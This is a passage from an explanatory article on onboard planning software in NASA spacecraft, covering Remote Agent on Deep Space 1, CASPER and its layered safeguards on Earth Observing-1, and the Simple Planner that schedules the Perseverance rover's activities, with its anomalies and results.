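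When Remote Agent started to prepare the ion engine, the engine carried out one of the preparatory commands correctly, but the message confirming this unexpectedly never reached Remote Agent. Without the confirmation, the executive sent the engine no further commands, so the thrusting planned for that day did not take place. The executive went on with the rest of the plan.

From then on, Remote Agent's state estimate was wrong because it did not reflect the step the engine had completed. Bernard and colleagues reported in 2000 that the message was lost somewhere between the flight software and the RAX manager, which relayed Remote Agent's messages, but the cause was still unknown. The developers had known that a lost message could have this effect. Resending each reading at regular intervals would have corrected the estimate, but they had left this out as beyond the scope of the experiment.

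The error did no harm partly because it only left Remote Agent with too little evidence that the engine was ready, so Remote Agent left the engine alone. If a lost message had instead led it to treat a running engine as idle, it could have planned activities that the flight rules forbade during thrust, such as taking pictures.

### What "100%" measured

After Friday's run, the Remote Agent team and JPL announced that the experiment had achieved 100% of its validation objectives. The objectives were a list of functions that the project had required in advance from each technology it was testing. Nayak and colleagues list 13 for Remote Agent. For example, the planner had to generate plans on board and replan after a failure, the executive had to recognise when a plan had failed, and Livingstone had to detect a fault and find a recovery.

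The list required each function to work in flight but did not specify how often or for how long. The thrusting lost on Friday therefore did not lower the score. As Rayman explains, Remote Agent had started the engine earlier in the week, and the objectives did not require it to do so again. This is a reasonable standard for a first test of new technology, and onboard planning had never had to meet it on a deep-space probe.

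One item on the list, that the executive carry out plans made on the ground as well as on board, is hard to match to the flight. The cancelled 12-hour run would have tested a ground-made plan, and Nayak and colleagues do not explain which part of the two later runs replaced that test.

The score also counts only successes that the team had defined beforehand. All four faults that Remote Agent diagnosed and overcame were simulations that engineers had chosen, with responses they had rehearsed on the ground. Its record with real surprises was more mixed. The planner handled the unfamiliar asteroid file. The lost message led to a missed period of thrust and a false state estimate that Remote Agent never corrected. Remote Agent could not handle the deadlock at all, so people had to find it and end the run.

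The published running times include hours when Remote Agent was not really in control. JPL's release gives the first run's length as 29 hours, from Monday morning to the stop command on Tuesday afternoon, but the executive had issued no plan commands for at least the last nine hours. Remote Agent's longest period of working control was therefore about 20 hours, in a run planned for 48.

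## Continuous plan repair on Earth Observing-1

CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), NASA's next onboard planner after Remote Agent, began as an experiment and became part of Earth Observing-1's routine operations. JPL built it into the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that could also analyse the satellite's images and request new ones.

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) had been in orbit since November 2000 and had completed its main mission, a one-year test of new land-imaging instruments. JPL had developed the package for another mission, TechSat-21, and adapted it for EO-1 after that mission was cancelled. EO-1 had cost more than $100 million and still had paying customers for its images, so a serious error would have been expensive.

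### From one image to the next

The experiment relied on Hyperion, an instrument that recorded 220 bands of visible and infrared light. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the satellite would monitor a volcano such as Mount Etna. Ground controllers send a list of targets as goals, and CASPER plans the images. After the satellite has photographed Etna, onboard software reads part of the image back from the data recorder and looks for hot spots in the infrared, which may be fresh lava. If it finds any, it gives CASPER the goal of imaging Etna again. CASPER changes the plan to make room, the satellite takes the second image, and the analysis runs again. If the first image shows no activity, the satellite does not send it to Earth.

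The analysis had to be simple because the processor was slow. It used only 12 of the 220 bands, six of them to detect clouds, and most of the detectors compared the brightness of each pixel with fixed thresholds. To tell whether a lake was freezing, for example, the software counted the ice and water pixels and calculated the proportion of ice. Other detectors identified floods and sea ice breaking up. Clouds could stop the detectors from working. In a March 2004 test, the first image was completely cloudy and the attempt to retarget the satellite failed.

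The engineering magazine Tech Briefs reports that the software took about an hour to analyse an image and respond. The satellite then had to wait until its orbit brought it back over the target. JPL's 2005 *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives a total reaction time of several hours, compared with several days when people analysed the images and wrote new commands.

According to JPL, ground controllers had to upload the follow-up observation before the detector ran, so the software in this loop decided only whether to take an image that people had already planned. This falls just short of the broadest kind of replanning authority, in which a spacecraft sets its own goals.

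Scientists wanted to give Earth Observing-1 longer campaigns, such as imaging a volcano on each of the next five passes, or until the eruption stopped. These were difficult to plan because a prediction of when the satellite would be overhead could be wrong by a couple of seconds two weeks ahead, and a typical image took only eight seconds to record. Open-ended campaigns would also have competed with ground contacts and other images that controllers had not yet scheduled.

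### How CASPER repairs a plan

Unlike Remote Agent, which planned one period at a time, CASPER always had a current plan and kept changing it. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) describes a cycle in which CASPER takes in any new goals and the spacecraft's latest state, calculates their effects on the rest of the plan, and repairs any conflicts. A conflict is a violation of a constraint in the planner's model, such as two activities together needing more power than the spacecraft has.

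The repair method came from ASPEN, JPL's general planning system. Rabideau, Knight and colleagues, in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*, set out the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. List the conflicts in the plan and choose one.
2. Choose a type of repair that could remove it. The planner may move an activity, add one or delete one. It may also break a broad activity into detailed steps, or change a value such as a duration.
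3. Settle the specifics, such as which activity to move and its new start time.
4. Make the change, recalculate its effects, and update the list of conflicts.
5. Repeat until no conflicts remain or the time limit runs out.

Developers supply rules of thumb that rank the options at each choice. These matter because a repair often causes a new conflict elsewhere. For instance, deleting an activity may free some power, but another activity may depend on the deleted one.

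Unlike Remote Agent's backtracking search, iterative repair keeps no record of earlier attempts, which saves memory and lets the planner try many changes quickly. However, it may retry a change that did not help, and it is not guaranteed to examine every possible plan. Rabideau and colleagues judge that such guarantees are not worth the computation. CASPER also gave each activity a fixed start time, whereas Remote Agent left a range. Fixed start times make it easy to calculate how much power or memory the plan uses at any moment, but they make a delay more likely to require a repair.

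A planner that keeps changing its plan could alter an activity just as the executive starts it. To prevent this, CASPER commits to each activity shortly before it begins, and after that it cannot change the activity. On EO-1, it also ignored any new goal due to start within 40 minutes, because it might not have had time to resolve the resulting conflicts.

Memory was another constraint. A week on EO-1 included about 100 observations and 50 ground contacts. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues calculate that a detailed plan for the full week would have needed about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32. CASPER therefore kept an outline of the week, filled in the details about six hours ahead, and deleted activities once they were over.

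### A volcano and a full recorder

Suppose the software finds lava in an image and requests another at 12:00 the next day. The request starts as one broad activity, which CASPER first breaks into steps, including turning the satellite, opening the instrument covers, recording the image and closing the covers. It then calculates how much recorder space the plan needs. A real observation filled a little over 20 gigabits, but this example assumes that each image takes exactly 20 gigabits and the recorder holds 60.

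| Time | Activity | Original plan (gigabits stored) | With the volcano image | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Image a lake | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 12:00 | Image the volcano | – | 40 | 40 |
| 14:00 | Image a forest | 40 | 60 | Deleted |
| 15:00 | Image a city | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 16:00 | Send images to Earth and erase them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conflict appears at 15:00, when the recorder would need to hold 80 gigabits. An image takes up space until the satellite erases it, so removing any of the four images, not just the city image, would resolve the conflict. An earlier downlink would also work, but in this example no ground station is in view before 16:00.

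CASPER tries moving the forest image, which it can move only to the satellite's next pass over the forest, two days later. This resolves the recorder conflict but creates a new one, because the new time overlaps with a ground contact. On the next round, CASPER deletes the forest image, which has the lowest priority, along with the turn and other steps that supported it. No conflicts remain, so the repair ends.

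The same conflict could arise without a new goal. The instruments often recorded several seconds longer than planned and used more space than CASPER had predicted. When the recorder reported less free space than the plan assumed, CASPER corrected its estimate and rechecked the remaining activities.

### Four levels of control

CASPER passed activities to an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), which turned them into commands for EO-1's original flight software.

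| Level | Main job | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ground controllers | Choose targets, book ground contacts, calculate when the satellite will pass over each target | Days to weeks |
| CASPER | Schedule activities and repair the plan | Tens of minutes |
| SCL | Issue commands, check their effects, retry after failures | Seconds |
| Original flight software | Control the spacecraft directly and run fault protection | Within a second |

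SCL stored the latest readings from the spacecraft in a database, which served as its state estimate. It checked the database before each command to confirm that the spacecraft was ready, and again afterwards to confirm that the command had arrived and worked. If the spacecraft was not ready, SCL could wait for a while. If an important command failed, SCL usually retried it. If the retry also failed, the expected change never appeared in the database, and CASPER could then repair the plan to account for the missing result.

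Ground controllers still made several of the decisions. They calculated the times and pointing directions for each target and uploaded them as a table, so CASPER could only choose from the opportunities in that table. They also managed the satellite's orbit and its reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it without using fuel. These wheels gradually build up momentum that the spacecraft has to shed. EO-1 had three wheels, which were harder to manage than four would have been, and JPL left the problem to people because it was complex.

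Scientists set the thresholds for detecting an eruption or a flood. Weekly scheduling on the ground also determined whether a possible follow-up would fit among the other images and contacts. If it would not, the satellite still took the first image, but controllers did not schedule the detector.

### Blocking one hazard at every level

Before the flights, specialists in each of EO-1's systems listed ways the new software could harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team then looked for a safeguard at each of the four levels and added all those it could build with reasonable effort. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of sunlight reaching the instruments through open covers.

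Ground controllers checked the satellite's orientation for every period when the covers would be open. CASPER's model allowed turns only when the covers were closed, so the instruments pointed at Earth while the covers were open. SCL checked the covers again just before each turn and did not start it if they were open. If the satellite still ended up pointing near the Sun with the covers open, the original fault protection put it into safe mode. To prevent overheating, Hyperion could stay on for no more than 19 minutes, and each of the same four levels had its own check that it was turned off in time.

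Other safeguards applied regardless of the hazard. The Autonomous Sciencecraft software ran on the data recorder's processor, not on the main computer. All its commands went through a small program called the bridge. Controllers could order the bridge to block the commands or shut the software down. The original flight software also rejected commands it classed as dangerous, whatever their source.

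These layers were not fully independent. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues mention that engineers generated many of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This avoided copying errors, but a wrong limit in the model could pass through both layers. JPL also reports that readings reached SCL too slowly for some time-critical commands, so engineers removed several of the checks on them. SCL then issued those commands much as an ordinary sequence would. The original fault protection was the main remaining onboard safeguard for these commands, and Tran and colleagues warn that it was not foolproof.

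### What went wrong in orbit

Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies from 2004 and 2005 in detail.

| Date | Cause | What detected it | Response on board | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2004 | A timing bug in the flight software made a successful processing step look like a failure | SCL | SCL blocked the first image analysis; CASPER deleted the second | Engineers traced the bug from logs |
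| Mid-July 2004 | SCL's model required a voltage reading that was valid only once the transceiver was on | SCL | SCL refused to start a downlink, then refused to erase the images | Controllers started the downlink by hand |
| 31 January 2005 | Controllers switched on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact | CASPER | CASPER deleted the next scheduled contact | Later contacts went ahead; engineers changed the model |
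| 26 February 2005 | A busy processor delayed the reading that showed an instrument cover had closed | SCL | SCL sent the "close" command again | None needed |

In all four cases the spacecraft's hardware was working, but the software had recorded or assumed something wrong about it. The layers prevented harm because they usually responded to a mismatch by refusing a command, removing an activity or repeating a harmless step. In July 2004, SCL wrongly blocked the downlink, but because the downlink had not happened, it also blocked the command to erase the images, which saved the data.

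The January 2005 case is more worrying. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. Controllers turned it on themselves, which created a conflict with the next planned contact because that contact included a command to turn it on. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting the contact. The controllers soon switched the transceiver off again, but by then it was too close to the contact's start time for CASPER to restore it safely.

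EO-1 had between five and eight contacts a day and could tolerate losing one, unlike a deep-space probe with only one contact a week. Tran and colleagues suggest that a planner should put off repairing a conflict until it has to, since the conflict may disappear. JPL had begun work on this approach but did not use it on EO-1.

In late 2004, NASA's Ames Research Center added Livingstone 2, a diagnosis system that succeeded the one on Deep Space 1. It was not running during any of these four anomalies. It could detect faults but not respond to them, and like its predecessor it modelled the spacecraft but not the software that controlled it.

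By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which led to lost images. Anomalies were more frequent after each new software release. The most common type was errors in the CASPER and SCL models, many of which had escaped testing because the ground simulators were based on wrong assumptions about the satellite.

The most damaging failure began when CASPER tried to separate two overlapping observations in February 2005. The repaired plan left the spacecraft in an unusual state that conflicted with every later observation. CASPER deleted those observations one after another, and EO-1 lost 11 images. Controllers noticed only when the expected images failed to arrive during ground contacts. They stopped the software, and engineers later patched the scheduling algorithm. The safeguards did not respond because an empty schedule broke none of their rules. JPL considered adding software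 to detect when EO-1 had been in an unusual state for too long and have CASPER correct it, but decided that this would change too much of the system.

A similar repair went wrong in June, again with two overlapping observations. This time CASPER committed to opening the instrument covers but not to closing them. It then deleted later observations because the open covers conflicted with them, but kept a command to turn the satellite back towards Earth. SCL found the covers open when it checked whether the turn was safe. It closed them and then carried out the turn, which returned EO-1 to normal. This is the strongest evidence for the layered design, because the planner had created a listed hazard and the executive corrected it without help.

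Some failures occurred outside the planning layers. The experiment ran separately from the main computer, which protected that computer but not the data recorder. In November 2003, the recorder switched off during imaging. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the new software had used up the processor's time and blocked a routine memory check for more than eight seconds. This triggered an existing fault response that cut the recorder's power. The flight software's documentation did not mention this response, and engineers found it only by reading the code.

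The JPL and Goddard teams agreed on a list of tests and a deadline for explaining the fault. If they hadn't found the cause after three weeks, they would resume flying and accept that the fault might recur. They planned to photograph a ground station so that they would have live telemetry if the fault recurred. They found the cause after two and a half weeks.

Early in 2005, a new image-summary program wrote its output over part of CASPER's memory. CASPER crashed, and the recorder's processor restarted with the original software in control. After a year of successful use and about 800 images, the teams decided to investigate for only two weeks before resuming, even if they had no explanation. They again found the cause. The Deep Space 1 project had also decided to continue with a known risk of failure, but its Remote Agent had only a few hours left to fly, while EO-1's operators were deciding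 how to work with the software for years. Chien and colleagues add that some of the satellite's operators became more willing than some of the software's developers to use it aggressively.

### Savings, science return and years of service

According to JPL's report, the software increased the science return per unit of data sent to Earth more than a hundredfold. The figure comes from observations of volcanoes, ice and floods, for which the software reduced 97,350 megabytes of recorded data to 837 megabytes for transmission, a factor of 116. A volcano's hot spots, for example, typically covered 5 to 30 pixels in an image of more than 260,000, and the satellite could send just those pixels with their locations. The factor measures the reduction in data sent, so it does not mean that scientists learned a hundred times as much.

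The report also estimates that the improvement is worth an extra $21.6 million a year. This estimate assumes a tenfold gain in science and applies it to the commercial value of EO-1's images, $2.4 million a year, but nobody paid the extra amount. The figures for operating costs are firmer. Annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, and the mission's manager attributed about half of the reduction to the software.

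Much of this saving came from routine work. By August 2005, CASPER had planned more than 2,700 images beyond those in the formal tests, but the satellite had retargeted itself based on its own analysis only about 300 times. Most of the time, people chose the targets and the software worked out how to photograph them. With the software doing this planning, scientists could request a new target two days ahead without major rework. Previously, controllers had chosen targets one to two weeks in advance and could make only a few late changes by hand. When equipment failures closed two ground stations that normally provided over half of EO-1's contacts, the team had new schedules within hours.

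Accounts of when the software entered service differ, partly because they count different milestones. In-orbit tests of its components began in March 2003. It first planned and took images on its own in January 2004, and first chose a follow-up from its own analysis that March. JPL declared the tests complete in May 2004. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) dates its use as the main operations system to November 2004. JPL's validation report gives that date in one place and January 2005 in others. A later JPL presentation dates onboard analysis on EO-1 from 2004 to 2017, which makes it by far the longest trial of the method.

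### Later satellites that retarget themselves

A deployment failure in December 2004 destroyed the next spacecraft to carry CASPER, the small Three Corner Sat, before the software could be used. CASPER flew again on the Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a satellite about 10 centimetres across that operated from December 2013 to January 2015. On IPEX, CASPER scheduled image capture and processing within the satellite's limits on power, storage and computing time.

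JPL had hoped to take the software to Mars as well. The Mars Odyssey orbiter's computer had room for the image analysis but not for CASPER or SCL, and the developers of the Perseverance rover later rejected CASPER in favour of a simpler planner.

EO-1 needed another pass to follow up what it had found, and recent work in Earth orbit has concentrated on responding faster. With a method called dynamic targeting, a satellite looks at the ground ahead, analyses the image, and aims its instrument before it arrives overhead. JPL calculates that a satellite in low orbit has 30 to 60 seconds to respond. Some of the more complex analysis on EO-1 took hours, but onboard processors made for neural networks can now analyse an image in tens of seconds or less, which makes dynamic targeting feasible.

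JPL (2025) reports a demonstration of dynamic targeting between July and September 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a mission that the Irish company Ubotica flies on a satellite named Hammer. Open Cosmos, which built and operates Hammer, says the satellite chooses where to aim within seconds. One use of dynamic targeting is to avoid clouds, which spoiled many of EO-1's images. Hammer had no separate camera for looking ahead, and JPL listed flying one as a next step.

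The decision in dynamic targeting is narrower than most of CASPER's. The satellite chooses where to point its instrument during the current pass and does not have to rearrange the week's observations, so a wrong choice normally loses one image.

NASA's *FAME* describes a larger project, Federated Autonomous Measurement, that would let satellites belonging to companies and space agencies assign observations to one another. If one satellite detects an eruption, for example, the system could request an observation from another operator's satellite. If that observation fails or a more urgent task displaces it, the system would automatically request a replacement. Each operator's own scheduler would still fit the request into its satellite's plan, so no single planner would control the whole response. On EO-1, by contrast, CASPER had information on every activity that competed for the recorder.

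FAME formally began in summer 2025, with targets of seven spacecraft by spring 2026, 20 by late 2027 and possibly 60 by summer 2028. Hammer and a second Open Cosmos satellite, Accenture-1, joined the programme in April 2026 (Byrne, 2026, *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL*). So far, these are only steps towards a demonstration. In 2025, JPL still listed FAME's onboard planner and its scheduling across many satellites as future work, and the CogniSAT-6 flights had shown only that a single satellite could redirect its own camera.

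## Perseverance's planner and the limits set on it

The planner on the Perseverance rover has to work longer on each set of instructions than CASPER, which ran a satellite that contacted the ground several times a day. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts 384 plans covering 656 sols, an average of 1.7 sols per plan, between 5 October 2023, when the planner took over routine operations, and 25 September 2025.

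Until then, the mission had used Curiosity's method, in which a master sequence starts smaller sequences at fixed times. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that Curiosity's smaller sequences finished more than 20% early on average. Ground operators had allowed so much time for each activity that one overran and cancelled the next in fewer than 1 in 100 plans.

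Perseverance now receives a plan file instead of a master sequence. The file gives each activity a priority, a predicted duration, a predicted energy use and a permitted time window. It also lists dependencies between activities. For example, pictures of a new location may start only after the drive has ended. The planner uses this information to schedule the activities.

JPL calls the whole system, including its ground tools, Simple Planner, a name that partly reflects a design policy. Moffi and colleagues explain that the designers targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted that some time and energy would remain unused, rather than having the planner search for the best possible schedule.

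### Placing activities one at a time

The planner processes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it calculates the valid start intervals, the times when the activity could begin without breaking a constraint. It starts with the window that ground operators allow and removes every start time that would conflict with a dependency or exceed a limit, such as the rover's peak power or the number of sequences it can run at once.

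Suppose the ground allows a half-hour observation with the rover's mast to start at any time from 11:00 to 15:00. It must follow a drive that should end at 12:00, so it cannot start before then. Another activity needs the mast from 13:00 to 13:30, so the observation cannot start between 12:30 and 13:30. It also cannot overlap with a communication window from 14:30 to 14:45, which rules out starting between 14:00 and 14:45. The possible start times are therefore 12:00 to 12:30, 13:30 to 14:00, and 14:45 to 15:00.

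The planner then checks heating and energy. Motors and instruments must be warm before the rover uses them, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning than in the afternoon. Activities that use the same hardware can share the heating. To keep the calculation short, the planner divides the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and assumes the temperature stays constant within each. It must also schedule naps, because the rover uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake. If the heating and the naps fit, the planner accepts the activity and goes on to the next.

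Perseverance's planner never moves or deletes an activity that it has already placed. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes the algorithm as greedy, with no lookahead and no backtracking, so it can miss a schedule that would fit every activity. If a high-priority observation can start at any time from 10:00 to 12:00, the planner will probably put it at 10:00. If a second observation needs the same instrument and can start only at 10:00, the planner leaves it out, whereas Remote Agent or CASPER could have moved the first one. Operators on the ground therefore have to foresee the conflict and change the priorities or narrow the first observation's window.

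Perseverance's planner is fast, partly because people have already chosen the rover's activities. In its first year, it took an average of six seconds to build a schedule on a 133 MHz processor that it shared with about 90 other programs. Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes, but on a processor several times slower.

Even without backtracking, the planner's running time grows quickly with the number of activities. In Chien's model of running time, the highest-order term is proportional to the cube of that number, so doubling the number of activities can multiply that term by eight. The planner therefore considers only a limited set of activities at once. The others wait in what the team calls a hopper and enter the set as the rover completes earlier ones.

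### Adjusting the schedule during the day

Building a schedule can take tens of seconds when the processor is busy, but ground operators expect activities to start within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. JPL therefore put the executive, which the team calls the Plan Controller, in a separate program that runs about once a second.

The executive can change start times without waiting for a new schedule. If the rover is idle, the executive checks whether a later activity could start now and, if so, pulls it forward. If an activity is due but not ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the executive delays it, and vetoes it if the delay becomes too long. The executive also starts heating later when the hardware is warmer than predicted and earlier when it is colder.

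Larger deviations call for a new schedule. The planner builds one when:

- a new plan takes effect or the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or the executive vetoes it or stops it;
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount;
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Together these events produce about 16 schedules per sol. The planner takes precedence over the software that steers the rover so that it can reschedule during a drive. The team wanted to keep the number of schedules low because constant rescheduling would have held up the driving.

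Delaying an activity can harm the one after it. Chien gives the example of taking pictures before a drive that must start by a set time. If the pictures overrun, the executive may have to delay the drive past its deadline and lose it. Ground operators can prevent this by setting a cut-off time at which the executive stops the pictures, finished or not.

Heated activities with narrow windows have a similar weakness. If an activity's start time can vary by less than 15 minutes, slightly slow heating can push it out of its window, and the rover drops it. The ground software now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes before any such activity so that the rover wakes up and starts heating sooner. This uses more energy, which the planner is meant to save, but the team judged that better than losing observations unnecessarily.

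### A sol with a short drive

The following example uses invented times and battery levels. The ground team requires the battery to be at least 60% charged when the next plan takes over. The team has also added an optional 15-minute film of dust devils, which uses 2% of the battery's capacity. The first schedule would leave the battery at 61% without the film, so the film does not fit.

| Activity | First schedule | What happens |
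|---|---|---|
| Heat the wheel motors | 10:00–11:00 | 10:00–10:40 |
| Drive | 11:00–13:00 | 10:40–12:00 |
| Photograph the new location | 13:00–13:30 | 12:00–12:30 |
| Film dust devils (optional) | Left out | 12:30–12:45 |
| Sleep | 13:30–15:50 | 12:45–15:50 |
| Send data through an orbiter | 16:00–16:15 | 16:00–16:15 |

The motors are warm 20 minutes early, so the executive moves the start of the drive up to 10:40. The ground team had allowed two hours, but the terrain is easy and the drive takes 80 minutes. It ends at 12:00, 40 minutes before the executive's updated end time, which is a large enough difference to trigger a new schedule.

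The planner goes through the remaining activities again. The pictures depend only on the drive, so they can start at once (the few seconds of planning are too short to show in the table). The rover has been awake for less time than predicted, so the planner now expects 65% at the end of the plan without the film and 63% with it. It adds the film and then schedules a longer sleep. The contact with the orbiter stays at the same time. If the drive had run late, the executive would have pushed the pictures back, and the planner would have left the film out.

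### What the planner may decide

Most of the planner's authority concerns timing, energy and whether to include extras. The ground keeps control of what the rover does.

| Subject | The planner may | The planner may not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Start activities earlier or later, and reorder them where the dependencies allow | Run an activity outside its permitted window |
| Heating | Choose when to start heating and adjust it to the actual temperature | Ignore the temperature an activity requires |
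| Sleep | Choose when the rover sleeps and wakes | Let sleep interfere with a communication window |
| Optional activities | Add them when time and energy allow | Add any that the ground has not listed |
| Commands | Start and stop sequences | Write or alter a sequence |
| Communication | Schedule other work around the windows | Move or cancel a window |

The planner cannot turn a wheel or take a picture directly. Each activity refers to sequences that people have written on the ground, and the planner sends requests to the rover's existing sequencing software to start them. It sends sleep and wake requests to the same program that handles such commands from Earth, and that program checks them against the communication windows.

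The mission doesn't use the broader dependencies to let one plan lead to very different days, though in principle it could. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, explain that the ground team has too little time each day to prepare for branching outcomes. After planning a drive, for example, the team will never return to find that the rover drilled a rock instead. This limit also makes plans easier to check. The team had intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol but found that simulating the most likely one was generally enough.

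The mission has left other abilities of the flight software switched off. One would let the planner keep an activity running for as long as resources last, and another would let it choose between versions of an activity that use more or fewer resources. Others would let it manage data storage, or pause an activity during a communication window and resume it afterwards. Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that the benefit of each feature did not justify the work of testing it and preparing the ground team to use it.

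Some hardware also needs exceptions. The switch for one heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm when it operates, which could disturb the force sensor or trip fault protection. Operators on the ground therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, although the planner would normally have it nap between them. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic compounds and minerals, has a narrow range of safe temperatures, and Waldram notes that it does not tolerate flexible heating well. It has still benefited, because cautious heating under the old method often left it warmer than was ideal for its measurements. Gaines reports that the quality of its spectra has improved.

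### The same checks as for human mistakes

JPL placed the planner above existing protections against errors in commands from the ground. One layer stops activities that conflict with each other or need the same hardware. Fault monitors track power draw, battery charge and temperatures, and other monitors check that the software is running properly. The team added monitors for the battery's charge and for errors in the plan.

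Unlike many of the executive's checks on Earth Observing-1, Perseverance's older protections did not come from the planner's model, so a wrong limit in a plan file should not automatically appear in them. But like that satellite's safeguards, they do not react when the planner merely drops a useful observation, so people on the ground have to notice the omission.

The scheduling tool on Earth uses the same algorithms as the planner on Mars. This helps the team predict the rover's behaviour, but it makes those predictions a less independent check, because an error in the algorithms could appear in both places. The commands also go through a separate, detailed simulation of the flight software.

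### Two years of results

The planner's totals come from three JPL talks, one by Waldram and two by Chien, both titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025, 2026).

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Schedules built | Activities requested by the team | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 6,917 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 10,688 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
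| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | – | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km | More than 10 |

By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven more than 45 km since landing, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Its rock cores include one it drilled in July 2024 from Cheyava Falls, a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbes. Scientists chose the rock, and the planner ran the three-sol plan that included the drilling.

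These totals show that the mission relies on the planner, but most of this work would have happened without it. The extra driving is better evidence of a gain. In about its first year, the planner added nearly 800 metres, or roughly 6% of the distance in the table's first row, and up to 75 metres in a single drive. It did this by starting drives earlier, which lets the rover go further because a drive often has a fixed time by which it must stop. Sequences written on the ground still end the drive if the battery runs too low.

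Optional activities provide a second measure. Chien calculates that 96% of them ran successfully over more than 300 sols from November 2024 onwards, adding about 7.7% to the activities the ground team had ordered directly. Chien calls the analysis informal. Another possible explanation for the high success rate is that the ground team is still too pessimistic. Hazelrig and colleagues report that optional activities tend to run even on days when the ground team's power model predicts no energy for them. A more accurate model on Earth could have allowed some of them without an onboard planner, but it could not have predicted which drives would finish early.

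The highest and newest published estimate is an increase in science productivity of more than 10%. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported the figure on 28 October 2026 and attributed it to a paper. What any such percentage means depends on the baseline. The rover's record before October 2023 would be an uneven one, because the rover then had a younger power source and was crossing different ground. Simulating the same sols with fixed times would avoid that problem, but the result would depend on how cautious the simulated margins were. The following day, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, described the reduction in idle time as significant.

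The planner's largest benefit may be that the rover loses fewer days to recharging. On sols 942 and 947, in October 2023, attempts to collect a sample failed. The planner switched the rover off after each failure instead of leaving it awake for the rest of the scheduled time. According to Moffi and colleagues, this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and the team could try again on the next sol without first spending a sol recharging. Chien also considers avoiding recharging days more valuable to science than the optional activities.

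The rover cannot always use the energy it saves. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and when it is almost full the planner keeps the rover's computer on to use up the surplus, so a rover that has saved a lot of energy can waste it by staying awake with nothing to do. Waldram suggests adding more optional activities, letting the battery run lower so that it has room for the saved energy, and bringing the mission's three power models, which still did not agree in March 2025, into closer agreement.

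### Anomalies and returns to the old method

By the end of January 2025, the team had filed 25 anomaly reports about Simple Planner, about 15% of the mission's total for the period. The team had caught most of the reported problems on the ground. Six reports involved failed activities, and Waldram attributes more of these failures to faulty heating data than to the planner's code. The ground team prepares that data with new scripts that still need manual review, so an operator's mistake can reach the rover.

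Gaines counts differently and lists five reports of flaws in the planner's flight software during the first year. Two led to lost activities. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, although its software was only part of the cause. In the other, the team activated a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and a hidden flaw made the software reject the plan file. Some other activities ran later than expected but were not lost.

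After each of these problems, the mission still used the planner for the next plan. It does return to the older method, a master sequence, during solar conjunction, for flight software updates, and for recovery from safe mode, so the ground team has to keep its skills and tools for both methods.

### From rejection to routine use

JPL engineers had tried to put a scheduler on Mars rovers before. In 2007 they proposed the scheduler CASPER for Spirit and Opportunity, together with AEGIS, software that picks out rocks in the rover's images and points an instrument at them. The mission approved AEGIS but turned CASPER down. Engineers also evaluated an onboard scheduler during Curiosity's early design, but the project did not adopt it. AEGIS reached Opportunity in 2010, Curiosity in 2016 and Perseverance in 2022.

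Hazelrig and colleagues record both refusals without giving reasons, but the different outcome for AEGIS suggests one. If AEGIS picks an uninteresting rock, the mission loses an observation, whereas a scheduler controls heating, sleep and the battery, on which everything else depends. A scheduler also changes how the whole ground team works.

Perseverance needed an onboard planner more than Curiosity did because it had to collect samples as well as study rocks, and so had to get more done per sol. An early analysis estimated that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols. JPL approved the planner in August 2015 and hoped to start using it 90 days after landing. But JPL paused the project in April 2020, while much of the ground software for ordinary operations was still unfinished, and didn't resume it until May 2022. By the time the planner took over, more than nine-tenths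 of the rover's planned mission of one and a half Martian years had passed, so it was too late to save most of those sols.

The delay had some advantages. The ground team gained more than two years of experience with the rover. The team had also used the new planning tools since landing, entering constraints such as the earliest and latest acceptable start even though the rover still ran on fixed times. Team members could therefore learn the new way of planning before the rover depended on it.

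After long testing on the ground, JPL gave the planner control of the rover in three trials between May and July 2023. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and communication windows, and the third ran a full sol of real work. That July, more than 150 staff attended a seven-session course.

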